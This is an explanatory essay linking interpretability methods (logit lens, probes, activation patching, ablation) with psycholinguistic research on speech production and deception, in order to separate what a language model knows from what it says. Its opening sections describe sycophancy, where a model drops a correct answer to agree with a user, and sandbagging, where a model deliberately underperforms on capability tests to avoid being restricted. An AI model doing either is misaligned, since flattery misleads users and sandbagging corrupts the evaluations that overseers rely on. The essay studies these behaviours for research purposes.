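# What a Language Model Knows and What It Says: Using Research on Speech Production to Tell Them Apart

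## How a language model produces an answer, and how it can fail to give one it has

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give a correct answer and then retract it when the user objects. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Canberra". The user says it is surely Sydney, and the model apologizes and agrees. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes a real example, in which GPT-4 names China as the largest rice producer of 2020 and switches to India after the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

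Ignorance probably doesn't explain the Canberra case. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes a correct reply to the same question from a model with only half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. But a model could know the answer and say something else in several ways. It may have had the answer but settled on agreeing with the user, or it may have settled on the right answer and then produced the wrong word.

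Research on human speech distinguishes message planning from formulation. Message planning means choosing the content to convey, which includes choosing to withhold or misstate what one knows. Formulation means finding the words, grammar and word forms for that content. A flatterer plans a false message and may word it perfectly. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue knows who they mean but can't find the name.

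Researchers call the model's behaviour in the Canberra case sycophancy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly, as a tendency to flatter or validate users even at the cost of accuracy. A narrower sense is more useful for separating knowledge from output, in which a model replaces an answer it would otherwise get right with the user's mistaken view. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) states this as a condition. Let y* be the true answer, c the user's claim and y the model's reply. Sycophantic agreement occurs when the reply matches a false claim (y = c and c ≠ y*).

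They count only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, one without the user's opinion in it. In much of this research, "knows" means only that the model passes this test. Passing shows that the model can produce "Canberra" when the user hasn't suggested another answer, but not whether anything like "Canberra" is active in the network when the model writes "Sydney".

The user can state a mistaken view in the question or after the model answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) call it capitulation when a model drops a stated answer because the user objects. The timing matters when examining the network because, by the time the user objects, the word "Canberra" is already in the transcript. A trace of it in the network might then come from rereading the conversation, without the model recalling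 the fact.

Sandbagging, which some authors call strategic underperformance, is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. It can produce the same wrong word for a different reason. For example, a geography exam might include the Australia question and warn that the developers will restrict the model if it scores high. The model might then answer "Sydney" to avoid being restricted, not to please a user. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the usual way to establish that the model has the ability. Researchers give the same model either an instruction to answer certain questions wrongly or a control instruction, and they count a correct answer under the control instruction as evidence that it knew.

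Developers and governments use test scores to judge which models are dangerous. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) raises the concern that models able to underperform on purpose would make those judgments systematically too low. A model that lacks a dangerous piece of knowledge and a model that withholds it can get identical scores. The right fix for a wrong answer also depends on its cause. A model that lacks the fact needs better training data, whereas a model that has the fact but defers to the user needs a change in what its training rewards.

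### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each model has its own fixed vocabulary of tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and everything that follows is arithmetic on these vectors.

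The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers; GPT-3 had 96 layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. For example, in "The capital of Australia is", a head at "is" can retrieve what earlier layers have computed at "Australia". Heads cannot bring information to a position from text that comes after it.

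Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it, so that at every position a layer performs the update

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

and the vector after the last layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers added along the way. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes into it stays there for later layers unless one of them actively deletes it. So if a middle layer has written something that favours "Canberra", that trace can survive even when later layers write something stronger in favour of "Sydney".

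After the last layer comes one more step, the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. For each token the model has a fixed list of weights; it multiplies the final vector by that list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts logits into probabilities by making each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. Between two rival answers only the difference counts. This is the logit margin:

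m = logit("Canberra") − logit("Sydney")

"Canberra" is then e^m times as probable as "Sydney". A margin of 2 makes it about seven times as probable, and a margin of −2 reverses the odds. The final vector is a sum, so the margin is too. Apart from a rescaling just before the unembedding, each head and each MLP adds a positive or negative amount to it. "Sydney" can therefore be more probable because nothing in the network raised the margin, or because some parts raised it a lot and others lowered it by more.

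The model now picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs again. Each run produces one token from only the model's weights and the text so far. In a reply such as "You're right, the capital is Sydney", the model picks the city's name last, when "You're right" has already made the wrong answer almost certain. The error may therefore have started several tokens before the wrong word. Experimenters often avoid this problem by asking for one-word or multiple-choice answers, where a single logit margin captures the outcome.

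### Four tools for looking inside

When a model's weights are public, researchers can read and alter every number in this process. A simplified version of the Canberra case, still imaginary, illustrates how, with each city's name treated as a single token. The neutral prompt is a request for the capital of Australia in one word, and the model answers "Canberra" with a margin of +3. The pressured prompt adds "I'm sure it's Sydney", and the model answers "Sydney" with a margin of −1.

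The unembedding, the final output step, normally acts only on the vector that leaves the last layer. The logit lens applies it to the vector after an earlier layer, such as layer 5 or layer 20, to show which tokens that layer favours. On the pressured prompt, the lens might show a jumble of tokens at layer 5, "Canberra" ranked first at layer 20 and "Sydney" ranked first from layer 27 on. That would suggest that the right answer formed and was then overtaken. If "Canberra" never ranked first at any layer, it would seem more likely that the user's claim had kept the answer from forming. The lens detects only output-ready information, meaning information the final step can turn directly into a token, and Lincroft and colleagues caution that information the model relies on later may not show up as a top-ranked token.

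A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations, the vectors it computes as it runs. The most common kind is linear. It multiplies the vector by a list of learned weights, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. A probe can't be trained on a single question, so for the Canberra case a researcher would run the model on hundreds of statements such as "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi" and "The capital of Kenya is Mombasa", save the vectors from one layer, label each as true or false and fit the weights. The researcher would leave Australia out of the training set and use it as the test. If the probe marks the Sydney claim as false in the same run where the model affirms it, then that layer holds information that separates truth from falsehood here, whether or not it is output-ready. But it is the probe that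 separates them, and Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, repeat a standing warning from this literature that finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a given activation to produce its output. The researcher saves activations from one run, writes them over the corresponding ones in a run on a different input, and observes the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Here the researcher saves the vectors from the neutral run, then repeats the pressured run with one vector, at one layer and one position, replaced by its neutral counterpart. Suppose the neutral run's margin is +3 and the patch raises the pressured run's margin from −1 to +2. Replacing that one vector was then enough to restore three quarters of the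 difference between the two original runs.

A sweep over all layers and positions shows where such swaps work. Swapping the last layer's vector at the last position trivially brings back "Canberra" every time, because the next token depends on nothing else. The earliest layer at which a swap at that position works is more informative, because after a swap at any earlier layer, later heads can still bring in the user's "Sydney" and undo the change. The choice of second prompt determines what the swap tests. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses prompts of the form "The capital of X is" and swaps in activations from other countries' prompts to find the components that extract the country's identity.

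Ablation disables a component to see what the model does without it. Suppose patching has pointed to one attention head in layer 22 that reads the user's word "Sydney" and writes to the last position. The researcher sets that head's output to zero and reruns the pressured prompt. If "Canberra" returns, the model needed the head to answer "Sydney", and the rest of the network could still produce the right answer. If the output is "Melbourne" or gibberish, the head had a more general function. Setting the output to zero is crude, though. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, lists the risk that zeroing creates internal states unlike any the network normally enters. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) uses a gentler method, which changes only a few of the values that set how strongly one position reads from another.

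### Where the answer can go missing

In the Canberra case, the gap between what the model has and what it outputs could lie in its knowledge, its choice of message, its wording or the final output step. Each possibility would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Where the gap lies | What happened in the Canberra case | Evidence one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model never reliably had the fact; its first answer was a lucky guess | Rewordings of the neutral question get wrong answers, and probes find no trace of the fact |
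| Choice of message | The model had the fact, and agreement with the user became the content of the reply | Probes find the fact; patches well before the last layers, or at the token that begins "You're right", change the city |
| Wording | The content of the reply was still Canberra, and the wrong name came out | The reply describes an inland city that planners built as the seat of government, and calls it Sydney |
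| Final output step | The network ranked the answers correctly, and a constant tilt toward whatever the user named decided the outcome | Adding one fixed number to the margin repairs the answers to many questions at once |

Missing knowledge and a constant tilt toward one answer are the easier problems to test for. Villuri and colleagues use this to diagnose failures on yes-or-no questions. If the logit margin still ranks true statements above false ones, a single numerical correction should repair the answers. If only a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, recovery requires access to the model's internals. If a probe can't distinguish them either, there is nothing to recover.

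It is harder to tell whether a model chose a different message or failed to put the one it had into words. All the layers of a transformer write into the same stream, and the design doesn't reserve some for content and others for wording, though training might still have produced such a division. For example, the final layers might form a late-layer expression stage, which only turns an already settled answer into output tokens. If models have such a stage, an answer that changes before it would resemble a flatterer's planned message, and an answer lost inside it would be closer to a slip of the tongue. If they don't, the depth at which "Sydney" overtakes "Canberra" isn't enough to tell which of the two happened.

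## How people turn a thought into words

*Speaking*, a 1989 book by the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt, gives the best-known account of how people plan a message and put it into words, and it has shaped research on speech ever since. Levelt's model has four main parts. A conceptualizer determines what to convey, a formulator finds the words and their sounds, an articulator controls the speech muscles, and a monitor checks the result.

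### One sentence from thought to sound

Suppose a man sees a goat in the garden next door and calls to his neighbour, "A goat is eating your roses."

He sees much more than he says. The goat is brown, the gate is open and rain is coming. He selects what serves his purpose, which is to warn her. He also chooses a perspective, since he could call the same animal a goat, a pest or, if it is his own, Bella. Levelt's *The ability to speak* (1995), a short restatement of the model, calls the result the message, a structure built from concepts for which the language has words. Here the message, which contains no words yet, would be something like EAT(GOAT, ROSES), together with the information that the eating is happening now and that the roses are the listener's.

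People who know the same thing can plan different messages about it. Levelt asked participants to describe a route drawn on a sheet lying flat on a table. Two thirds gave directions as if following their own gaze across the sheet, and one third as if walking along the route. For the last stretch, the first group said "left" and the second said "right", and both were correct.

The formulator turns the message into a plan for speech, starting with grammar. It retrieves words for the concepts and fits them together. The verb "eat" needs a subject, so "goat" becomes the subject. Because there is one goat and the action is in progress, the verb becomes "is eating". Next the formulator retrieves the sounds of the words and divides them into syllables, which don't always follow the boundaries between words or their parts. "Eating" consists of "eat" and "-ing", but people say "ea-ting". Levelt gives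 the example of "demand it", which people pronounce "de-man-dit".

The articulator carries out this plan with the lungs, larynx, tongue and lips. Levelt proposes that speakers keep a mental store of ready-made movements for syllables, so the man doesn't have to work out how to pronounce "goat" each time he says it. The steps happen in order for each piece of the sentence separately, so he can be saying "a goat" while he is still looking for the word "roses".

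The monitor relies on the same system that lets the man understand other people. He hears his own voice, and he can also attend to his inner speech before it becomes sound. If he says "a sheep" by mistake, he may stop and correct himself: "A sheep, er, a goat is eating your roses." Levelt analysed about 1,000 spontaneous self-corrections. Speakers broke off as soon as they noticed the problem, sometimes in the middle of a word, though noticing could take a syllable or more. After an outright error, they tended to say "no" or "sorry". When their words were correct but not specific enough, they preferred "rather" or "that is".

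Levelt is much less confident about the conceptualizer than about the other parts. Speakers give most of their attention to what they want to say and find the words almost automatically, at two or three a second. Yet he considers the choice of content poorly understood, and he warns against treating it as a single process that researchers could isolate from the rest of human intelligence. The term "message planning" therefore mostly names a task that speakers must do somehow, rather than a known mechanism. There is better evidence that formulation is a mechanism, because experimenters have been able to separate its parts.

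### How a speaker finds one word

*A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) proposes an account of how people find single words. A computer model called WEAVER++ implements the core of the theory. Someone who sees a clear picture of a goat can start saying "goat" within 600 milliseconds. According to the theory, in that time the speaker prepares the concept, selects a word, retrieves its sounds and prepares the speech movements, strictly in that order.

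The theory splits a word into two entries, the lemma and the word form. The lemma holds grammatical information, for example that "goat" is a noun or that the French word "mouton" (sheep) is masculine. In the 1989 book, the lemma also included the word's meaning, but by 1999 Levelt had moved meaning into the concept. The word form holds the sounds and the stress pattern. As Ecke and Garrett explain, a speaker who has reached only the lemma doesn't yet have the word's sound structure.

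The pronoun "we" and the adjective "wee" have separate lemmas, because their grammar differs, but they share a word form. Jörg Jescheniak and Levelt used such pairs to find out why people are slower to name things with rare names. Levelt puts the difference between "moth" and "mouth" at about 200 milliseconds. If the delay arose in selecting the lemma, "wee" should be as slow as other rare words. If it arose in retrieving the word form, "wee" should be faster, because people say "we" so often. Participants produced rare words like "wee" as fast as common words like "me", and much faster than equally rare words like "vile". The delay therefore seems to arise when speakers retrieve the form.

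Selecting a lemma involves competition. The concept GOAT activates related concepts such as SHEEP, which activate lemmas of their own. In a model by Ardi Roelofs, the chance of selecting a lemma at any moment equals its share of the total activation:

P(goat) = activation of "goat" ÷ activation of all lemmas together

Suppose, for illustration, that "goat" has 8 units of activation and its rivals have 2 in total. The chance of selecting "goat" is then 0.8 at each moment, and the speaker waits 1.25 moments on average. If the rivals rise to 8 units, the chance drops to 0.5 and the average wait grows to 2 moments. A checking mechanism in the model normally stops a rival from being selected, so competition usually delays the speaker and only occasionally produces "sheep" instead.

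### Slips, delays and missing names

Researchers first inferred separate stages from slips of the tongue. Levelt (1993) cites a count of 200,000 spoken words containing 86 wrongly selected words and 105 other slips, or about one error per thousand words. Though rare, slips follow patterns. In the 1970s Merrill Garrett observed that when speakers swap two whole words, the words usually belong to the same grammatical class and may be some distance apart. In one of Levelt's examples, "Seymour sliced the knife with a salami", two nouns have changed places and the sentence is still grammatical. When speakers swap sounds, as in "rack pat" for "pack rat", the words are usually close together and their grammatical class doesn't matter. Garrett concluded that speakers assign words to grammatical roles at one level and put sounds in order at another.

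Other slips replace a word with one of related meaning. Levelt's example is a speaker who said "Don't burn your toes" but meant "fingers". This is the simplest human case of a correct message with a wrong word.

Slips show only what happens when speech goes wrong, so psychologists also study correct speech by measuring how long people take to name pictures. In the picture-word interference task, participants name a picture as fast as possible while ignoring a distractor word that appears shortly before, with or after it. People are slower to name a sheep when the distractor is "goat" than when it is "house". In Roelofs's model, this happens because "goat" receives activation from both the picture and the distractor, which makes it a stronger competitor. W. R. Glaser and F.-J. Düngelhoff (1984) varied the timing and found the largest delay when the picture and word appeared together. Roelofs's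 model closely reproduced how the delay changed with timing.

Distractors that sound like the picture's name speed naming up instead. Even a shared stress pattern helps. In an experiment by Paul Meyer, participants named a picture of a cigar faster after hearing "saloon", which has the same stress pattern as "cigar", than after hearing "salmon", which doesn't. Since words of similar meaning slow naming while words of similar sound speed it up, the two probably act on different steps.

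Levelt and Linda Wheeldon tested for separate steps in another way. They had participants produce two-syllable words, both common and rare, built from either common or rare syllables. Rare words took longer, and so did words with rare syllables. When a rare word also had rare syllables, the two delays added up, as they would if people first retrieved the word form and then the movements for its syllables. Of the two syllables, only the second one's frequency mattered, which fits the idea that people don't start a word until they have all of its syllables ready.

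In later experiments on interference, a distractor of related meaning sometimes slowed naming, sometimes sped it up and sometimes made no difference. Rasha Abdel Rahman and Alissa Melinger account for most of these results with a model that keeps concepts and words as separate levels but has them active at the same time, reinforcing each other, rather than one after the other. In this model, relatedness speeds naming mainly through its effect on concepts and slows it mainly through competition among words. The net effect depends on how many competing words are active and how close they are to the target.

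Nearly everyone occasionally has a word on the tip of the tongue, typically about once a week. The word is often a name, and the experience becomes more common with age. In *The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill (1966) induced several hundred of these states by reading out definitions of rare English words and asking participants for the words. Before participants found the word, they knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and which syllable carried the main stress. This information was more accurate the closer they were to finding the word.

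In a tip-of-the-tongue state, formulation fails only partway, because the speaker retrieves some of the word's form but not the rest. Roger Brown and David McNeill's participants were neither simply ignorant of the word nor hiding it.

But a tip-of-the-tongue state is the feeling that one can or will remember something (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025, *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*), and this feeling is an imperfect guide to what a person has in memory. Koriat and Lieblich (1974), in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know ...*, ran a modified version of the 1966 experiment with 56 participants. They broadly confirmed the original findings, though accuracy varied a great deal between kinds of tip-of-the-tongue state. They also found that participants who said they didn't know the missing word could still identify some of its features.

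Psychologists disagree about why people in a tip-of-the-tongue state can't find the word. People in this state often keep thinking of a similar but wrong word, and one theory is that the wrong word blocks the right one. Gregory Jones tried to create such blocks by giving people a definition, such as "medieval forerunner of chemistry" (alchemy), along with a word that sounds like the answer, such as "axial". The competing theory is that the right word is only weakly active and needs more activation. Meyer and Bock (1992) compared the theories in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* by following definitions with cue words that were related to the target in sound, related in meaning or unrelated. Related cues helped people find the word, and sound cues helped more than meaning cues. This result is hard to reconcile with blocking, and it suggests that people in this state mainly lack the word's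 sound.

Whether speakers reach a word's lemma, its grammatical entry, before its sound is harder to establish. Italian speakers with a word on the tip of the tongue often know its grammatical gender, which supporters of the lemma took as evidence that speakers reach the lemma first. Caramazza and Miozzo (1997) point out that in all the most influential models of the time, speakers had to reach the lemma before the sound. If those models are right, an Italian speaker who can report the first sound of the missing word should also know its gender. Researchers were still arguing over this at the end of the 1990s, and Caramazza went on to challenge the idea of the lemma itself. The evidence that meaning and sound are separate is much stronger than the evidence for a grammatical step between them.

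### Dell's rival account

In 1986 the psychologist Gary Dell published a computer model designed to reproduce the statistics of speech errors. It is a network with three main layers: one for features of meaning, one for words and one for individual sounds. Like Levelt's account, it goes from meaning to sound in two steps, but every connection runs both ways, so partly active sounds can influence which word is selected.

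Suppose a speaker wants to say "cat". The features of a cat activate the word "cat", which begins to activate its three sounds. Some of the features, such as being a mammal, also fit a rat, so "rat" becomes slightly active too. The vowel and the final "t" of "cat" then send activation back to every word that contains them, including "rat". "Rat" now gets support from both meaning and sound, whereas "dog" gets it only from meaning and "mat" only from sound. Dell's model therefore predicts more slips like "rat" for "cat" than there would be if resemblances in meaning and sound acted independently, and collections of real slips do contain more. Feedback from sounds to words also explains why slips tend to produce real words.

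In WEAVER++, sounds don't feed back to lemmas, so its supporters explain the surplus of errors like "rat" for "cat" through the monitor, which is the speaker's check on inner speech. In a conversation about pets, a speaker will easily catch "mat" but can miss "rat" because its meaning is close to that of "cat". The surplus would then come from the errors that speakers fail to catch, and wouldn't be evidence of how the errors arise.

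The two accounts also differ on what happens to words that a speaker considers but doesn't choose. If selection must finish before sound retrieval starts, "dog" may become active while someone is naming a cat, but its sounds should not. If activation flows freely, the sounds of "dog" should become at least slightly active. Early experiments found that the meaning of "dog" was active but its sounds were not, which favoured strict order, and a critical replication found the same. But when people named a picture of a couch, the sounds of "sofa" did become active. Levelt suggested that speakers sometimes select both words when either would do. Blends of words fit this suggestion, since people tend to merge near-synonyms, such as "close" and "near" into "clear", and hardly ever merge words like "cat" and "dog". However, the suggestion repairs the strict-order theory by adding an exception that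 Dell's model doesn't need.

Evidence from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, also favours Dell's model. He and his colleagues reproduced the naming errors of a varied group of patients by changing only two settings of the network, the strength of its connections and the rate at which activation fades. Levelt's side has the better record on naming times, which WEAVER++ predicts in detail. Both sides may be right about different occasions. Levelt suggested that feedback might occur mainly when something goes wrong, in a system that otherwise runs in one direction.

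Thirty years after *Speaking*, most researchers accepted that people plan speech at several levels, in sequence, and build utterances piece by piece. They also thought the system was less modular than Levelt had proposed. David Kemmerer reviewed brain studies and found that the stages use broadly different circuits and activate them one after another, though dividing words into syllables and preparing speech movements share a region. Marina Laganaro reviewed research on how speakers prepare articulation and found evidence that information about sounds starts passing to the next step before the earlier one has finished.

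More recent work on natural speech complicates the order in a different way. Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, start from the point that speakers needn't plan words in the order in which they say them. They use the sentence "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail". After the first six words, many verbs could follow. The rest of the sentence narrows the choice sharply, and a speaker may have planned some of that before saying "send". To measure what the later words add, they calculate

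log p(word | earlier and later words) − log p(word | earlier words)

This value is positive when the rest of the sentence makes the word more likely than the earlier words alone did. Shiva Upadhye and Richard Futrell then examined slips in which speakers substituted one word for another. Speakers were more likely to say a wrong word if it was a probable continuation of what they had already said, and less likely if it was probable given what came next. Upadhye and Futrell link the influence of earlier words to how easily a word comes to mind, and the influence of later words to the speaker's goal. People can therefore say a wrong word because of the words before it, without any change in what they mean.

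### Where a lie arises

Suppose the man calls out, "A sheep is eating your roses." The neighbour hears the same sentence whether it is a slip, a lie or an honest mistake. If it is a slip, the man's message contained GOAT but he selected the wrong lemma, and he will probably correct it when he hears himself. If he is lying, perhaps because the goat is his and his other neighbour keeps sheep, the message itself contained SHEEP. He retrieved the right word for it, gave it the right sounds and said what he intended to say, so the monitor has nothing to correct. If he mistook the goat for a sheep, he planned an honest message from a false belief.

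In Levelt's model, deceit belongs to the conceptualizer, along with politeness, wit and sarcasm, and this includes polite falsehoods such as praising a meal one disliked. The formulator puts whatever message it receives into words, with no access to whether it is true. One would therefore expect someone who lies by calling a goat a sheep to speak grammatically and stay consistent, perhaps by adding that the animal was woolly. Someone who says "sheep" by a slip of the tongue should go on describing a goat.

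McCornack, Morrison and colleagues (2014), in *Information Manipulation Theory 2*, built a theory of deception on speech production research. They treat deception as a form of problem-solving, in which a speaker in an awkward situation looks for something quick and workable to say. The theory covers much more than flat lies. It uses the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. A speaker can mislead by covertly breaking any of these principles. If someone asks whose animal it is, the goat's owner could name someone else, mention only that the gate was open, start talking about the weather or mumble something vague.

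Older theories usually had the speaker decide to deceive before composing the message. McCornack and his co-authors allow the intention to deceive to arise while the person is speaking, or even afterwards. This fits Levelt's view that people build sentences piece by piece. The owner of the goat might begin an honest sentence, foresee trouble at the word "my" and change what he was going to say. The false part would still be a choice of content, but one made mid-sentence.

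*Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), published twelve years after the theory, is its first formal test. It tested two hypotheses. The first was that deceptive messages contain falsehoods more often than unclear statements, and unclear statements more often than irrelevant ones. The second was that speakers are more likely to falsify a piece of information the more problematic it is. If the second is right, an otherwise true account could contain one planned falsehood. The theory has had so little formal testing that it is more useful as a possible account of how deception works than as an established one.

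Researchers have far more data on how long lying takes. In a typical experiment, participants answer simple questions on a computer, truthfully on some trials and falsely on others. Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues pooled more than a hundred such studies in a 2017 meta-analysis, *Lying Takes Time*, and found that lies were considerably slower on average, with large differences between studies. This fits the idea that a liar has to hold back the true answer and construct another message.

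Response times alone, however, don't show where the extra work happens. A participant who must press "no" when the truth is "yes" might plan the false message easily and then struggle to hold back the true word, so part of the delay would come from formulation or even from moving the hand. The laboratory also makes telling the truth unusually easy, because participants have nothing awkward to explain and the experimenter tells them when to lie. Outside the laboratory, an untruth may be the quickest way out of a difficult situation, as McCornack and colleagues suggest, and a tactful truth may take longer to compose. A delay is therefore weak evidence of a lie in any particular conversation.

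### Speaking to a particular listener

Flattery and tact depend on who is listening, so a speaker has to take the listener into account at some point. People may plan for the listener from the start, or they may first plan from their own point of view and then adjust. Horton and Keysar (1996) tried to determine which in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, where common ground means the information that a speaker and a listener share.

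The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Audience design* use two triangles to illustrate an experiment by William Horton and Boaz Keysar. A participant describes the larger triangle to a partner. The participant can also see a smaller triangle, which the partner sees in only one of the two conditions. "The big triangle" makes sense if the partner sees both, but "the triangle" is enough if the partner sees only the larger one. With unlimited time, speakers said "big" only when the smaller triangle was common ground. Under time pressure, they stopped making the distinction. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers don't take common ground into account in their initial plans, and that they screen those plans for problems afterwards.

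The result is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't prove it. Speakers might start planning for the listener immediately, but this planning might take more effort than they can spare when hurried. Some researchers also doubt that people usually consult anything like a record of what each listener knows. They think speakers rely mostly on ordinary memory, since seeing a person reminds them of what they have shared, and only occasionally stop to consider what that person knows.

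In a later experiment, Liane Wardlow Lane and Michael Liersch (2012) offered speakers points or cash for keeping the hidden object secret. The incentive made speakers more likely to say "big", which gave away that a smaller object was there. Deciding not to convey a fact evidently doesn't stop the fact from influencing what a person says.

Such tasks are narrow. Most studies in this area have people name or describe objects by size, colour, shape or pattern, and only a small but growing number ask for descriptions of events (Do, 2022). Work on events by Anna Papafragou and Myrto Grigoroglou found that both children and adults described them differently depending on the listener's goals and on whether they could interact with the listener. A 2013 commentary, *All P's or mixed vegetables?*, argues that most experiments on speech production don't involve real conversation partners in natural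 tasks, so there is little evidence for the standard view that speakers ignore feedback as they plan. It suggests trying to listen to someone without nodding or saying "uh-huh", which usually makes the speaker hesitant.

Researchers therefore still don't know whether a tactful speaker plans the tactful remark from the start or drafts a frank one and withdraws it before speaking. Either way, the spoken remark is a planned message. If there was a frank draft, the spoken words may show no trace of it, and researchers would have to look for it in what happened before the person spoke.

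## Matching the stages of speaking to the parts of a model

Engineers used to build text generators with separate modules for choosing content and for putting it into words. Reiter's 1994 paper *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* compared five such systems, one of which wrote online documentation for complex machinery. Their builders followed quite different linguistic theories and were generally not trying to imitate people. Yet in all five, information flowed in one direction through the same three stages. A content module chose the information to convey, a sentence planner chose the main words and the grammatical relations between them, and a surface generator turned the result into an English sentence.

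Reiter attributes this agreement to the engineering effort that a one-way chain saves. Five modules need only four connections in a chain, but 20 if every module sends information to every other. The chain does some things badly. In French, for example, "le" and "la" both shorten to "l'" before a vowel, so a pronoun that is clear when one module chooses it can become ambiguous when a later module sets the word order. Reiter suggests that such flaws may be worth accepting for a system that engineers can debug.

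In a chain like this, the source of a wrong answer is easy to find. If one of these systems wrote that the capital of Australia is Sydney, an engineer could read the message that the content module had passed on. If the message contained Canberra, the error came from the wording, and if it contained Sydney, the error came from the choice of content or from the database.

Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, point out the parallel between the classical pipeline and Levelt's stages. They also note that the pipeline's last module is universal, so different projects can reuse it. Later systems map data straight to text, with a single model handling all the steps implicitly. A transformer has no separate modules for these steps either, so there is no message between content and wording that an engineer could inspect.

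Some recent designs restore the separation between planning a message and wording it. *Large concept models*, which *The Future of AI* (2025) reviews, reason over vectors that represent meanings, and a separate decoder turns the result into text or speech. *Mind-Paced Speaking* (2025) pairs two language models, a "Formulation Brain" that writes out the reasoning and an "Articulation Brain" that composes the spoken reply. These names don't match Levelt's, because the Formulation Brain does something closer to message planning and the Articulation Brain does the wording. In an ordinary transformer, researchers have to look for the dividing line, and there may not be one.

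### Two places to draw the line

A transformer's computations form a grid, with layers along one axis and the text's tokens along the other. Researchers have tried to divide the grid along both axes.

A model can also be divided by depth, within the pass that produces a single token. The early and middle layers would settle the content, and the last layers would find the word. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) found that a model's ranking of multiple-choice options stops changing at a fixed layer, and *For What Reason?* (2026) concludes from patching that later layers mainly pass on a decision. But the ranking settles more sharply when the options are labeled with letters or ordinary numbers than with roman numerals. The label doesn't change what an option means, so this result makes it harder to treat that layer as a boundary between content and wording. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in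 Transformers* (2026) describes coarse phases of exploration, selection and refinement, without fixed boundaries between them.

Dividing the grid by token position separates reading the input from producing the output. In the Canberra case, the vectors at the user's "I'm sure it's Sydney" would belong to reading, and those at "You're right, the capital is Sydney" to production. This boundary is much easier to locate, because the transcript shows where the input ends. It also has a basis in psychology. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) explains that psycholinguists generally treat comprehension and production as related but distinct abilities, and that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

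However, this division separates a listener's work from a speaker's, whereas Levelt's separates two parts of a speaker's work, message planning and formulation.

### Where instructions take effect

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, divided the grid by token position to find out where an instruction has its effect. They gave models from three families (Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5) five kinds of yes-or-no judgement about a short text:

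- whether it is grammatical, as in "The patient care for Adam"
- whether it contains a stereotype
- whether its reasoning is consistent
- whether it fits common knowledge, as in "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's child."
- whether its last sentence follows from a story, for example about which container holds a banana that someone has moved

The researchers gave each task in three versions, with the instruction before the text, with the instruction after it, or with four solved examples instead of an instruction. For every layer, they averaged the vectors at the tokens of the text and trained a linear probe to predict the correct judgement. They did the same for the output tokens.

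The probes' accuracy varied across the three versions by at most 0.7 percentage points at the input tokens and by up to 2.2 points at the output tokens. Waldis and colleagues then compared probe accuracy with the models' performance using Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. Probe accuracy at the output tokens tracked performance fairly closely (τ = 0.62), but accuracy at the input tokens didn't (τ = −0.15).

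The contrast is weaker for individual questions, where information at the input tokens had some relation to the answers in every task, with τ between 0.15 and 0.37, against 0.22 to 0.70 at the output. The models also averaged only 63 to 66 per cent on these tasks, where guessing would give about 50. The relation at the output may be partly an artefact, because the answer word is already in the text by the time a model computes a vector for it, so a probe there could simply be detecting "yes" or "no". Consistent with this, the output probes agreed with the models' answers most often in the earliest layers.

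The blocking experiment doesn't depend on probes. Waldis and colleagues stopped the attention heads from carrying information from the instruction to anything after it, and accuracy fell by 58 points. When they blocked only the route from the instruction to the text under judgement, accuracy fell by 4 points. So the models needed the instruction mainly when producing an answer, and hardly at all while processing the text. The 58-point drop probably exaggerates the effect. A drop that large from about 66 per cent leaves accuracy at about 8 per cent, far below guessing, which suggests that the models had mostly stopped replying with "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues treat the drop as an upper limit because the instruction also specifies the form of the answer.

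In a side experiment that bears more directly on wording, they told the models to swap the labels, answering "no" where "yes" was correct and vice versa. Performance fell by up to 20.9 points, but the probes found almost as much information about the judgement as before at both the input and the output. This looks like a failure of formulation, though a model that ignored the swap would produce the same result.

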